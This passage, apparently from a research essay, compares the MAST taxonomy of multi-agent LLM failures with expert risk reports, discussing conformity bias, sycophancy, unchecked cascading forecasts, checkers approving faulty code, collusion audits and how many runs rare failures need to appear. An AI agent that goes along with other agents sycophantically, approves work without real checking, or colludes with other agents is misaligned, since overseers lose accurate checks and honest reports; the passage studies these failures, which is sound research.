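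MAST has no entry for conflict, collusion, mixed motives, monoculture collapse or conformity bias. The agents in each recorded run worked on a common task, so conflict over targets was unlikely, and collusion makes little sense among agents that are supposed to cooperate. Even many more runs of the same kind would probably not reveal these failures.

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias may well have happened in the recorded runs in ways no annotator could identify. Suppose one agent writes a program and another checks it, and both miss the same bug because they use the same model. The annotator sees the checker approve faulty code and records an incorrect check. To find out whether the shared model was responsible, someone would have to repeat the run with a different model as the checker. MAST mostly describes what a reader can see in a transcript, while the expert reports often describe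 causes.

A transcript also doesn't show which of its problems caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps are the most common entry in MAST, but engineers would probably gain more by fixing the checks.

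### Three forecasts and 3,211 failed runs

Later experiments have recorded some of the failures that MAST left out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents had to agree on a probability for a prediction market:

- An agent with a minority view abandoned it after criticism from the others.
- Agents late in a chain gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence.
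- Agents that were trying to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates.

According to the paper, the first two cases fit MAST's categories, but no single entry covers the third. The Gradient list arguably covers all three, with conformity bias matching the lost minority view and the midpoint, and cascading failures matching the unchecked evidence, but its entries are broader and so easier to match.

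Three cases can't show how common such failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a much larger sample, with 3,211 failed runs and 26 types of failure. One of the rarest types was sycophancy, in which an agent goes along with others instead of correcting them. Reid and colleagues had already linked conformity bias to sycophancy in their 2025 report, citing earlier research on it, so the larger sample confirmed a failure experts knew about and showed that it was rare in these runs.

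The study also measured how many failed runs it takes to find the different failure types. A sample of 50 contained 80.8% of the 26 types on average, or about 21. A sample of 2,000 contained 99.2%. Finding the last few types therefore took far more runs than finding the first 21, much as a fuzzer needs more runs to find later bugs.

MAST's original sample had 150 traces. If the runs were independent, a sample of that size had only a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, but an 86% chance of missing one that occurs in one run in 1,000. An expert who already suspects a rare failure can design a test for it instead of waiting for it to turn up.

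But the 99.2% is a share of the 26 types in the full sample, not of all the ways a group of agents can fail. A failure that occurs only when agents have competing targets could be common in a real company and still be absent from every run.

Automated searches have the same limit if they test agents separately. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses explanations of earlier failures to create new tests. It examined 22 agent configurations on ten benchmarks and collected 1,244 failures, from which it produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. Each configuration apparently contained a single agent, so the search could not have found the conflict over purchase orders.

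Before a search for group failures can begin, somebody has to choose which agents to put together and what to count as a failure. The expert reports can help with both choices. For example, *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of cooperating agents for collusion, a failure that MAST does not include, and cites Hammond and colleagues' report.
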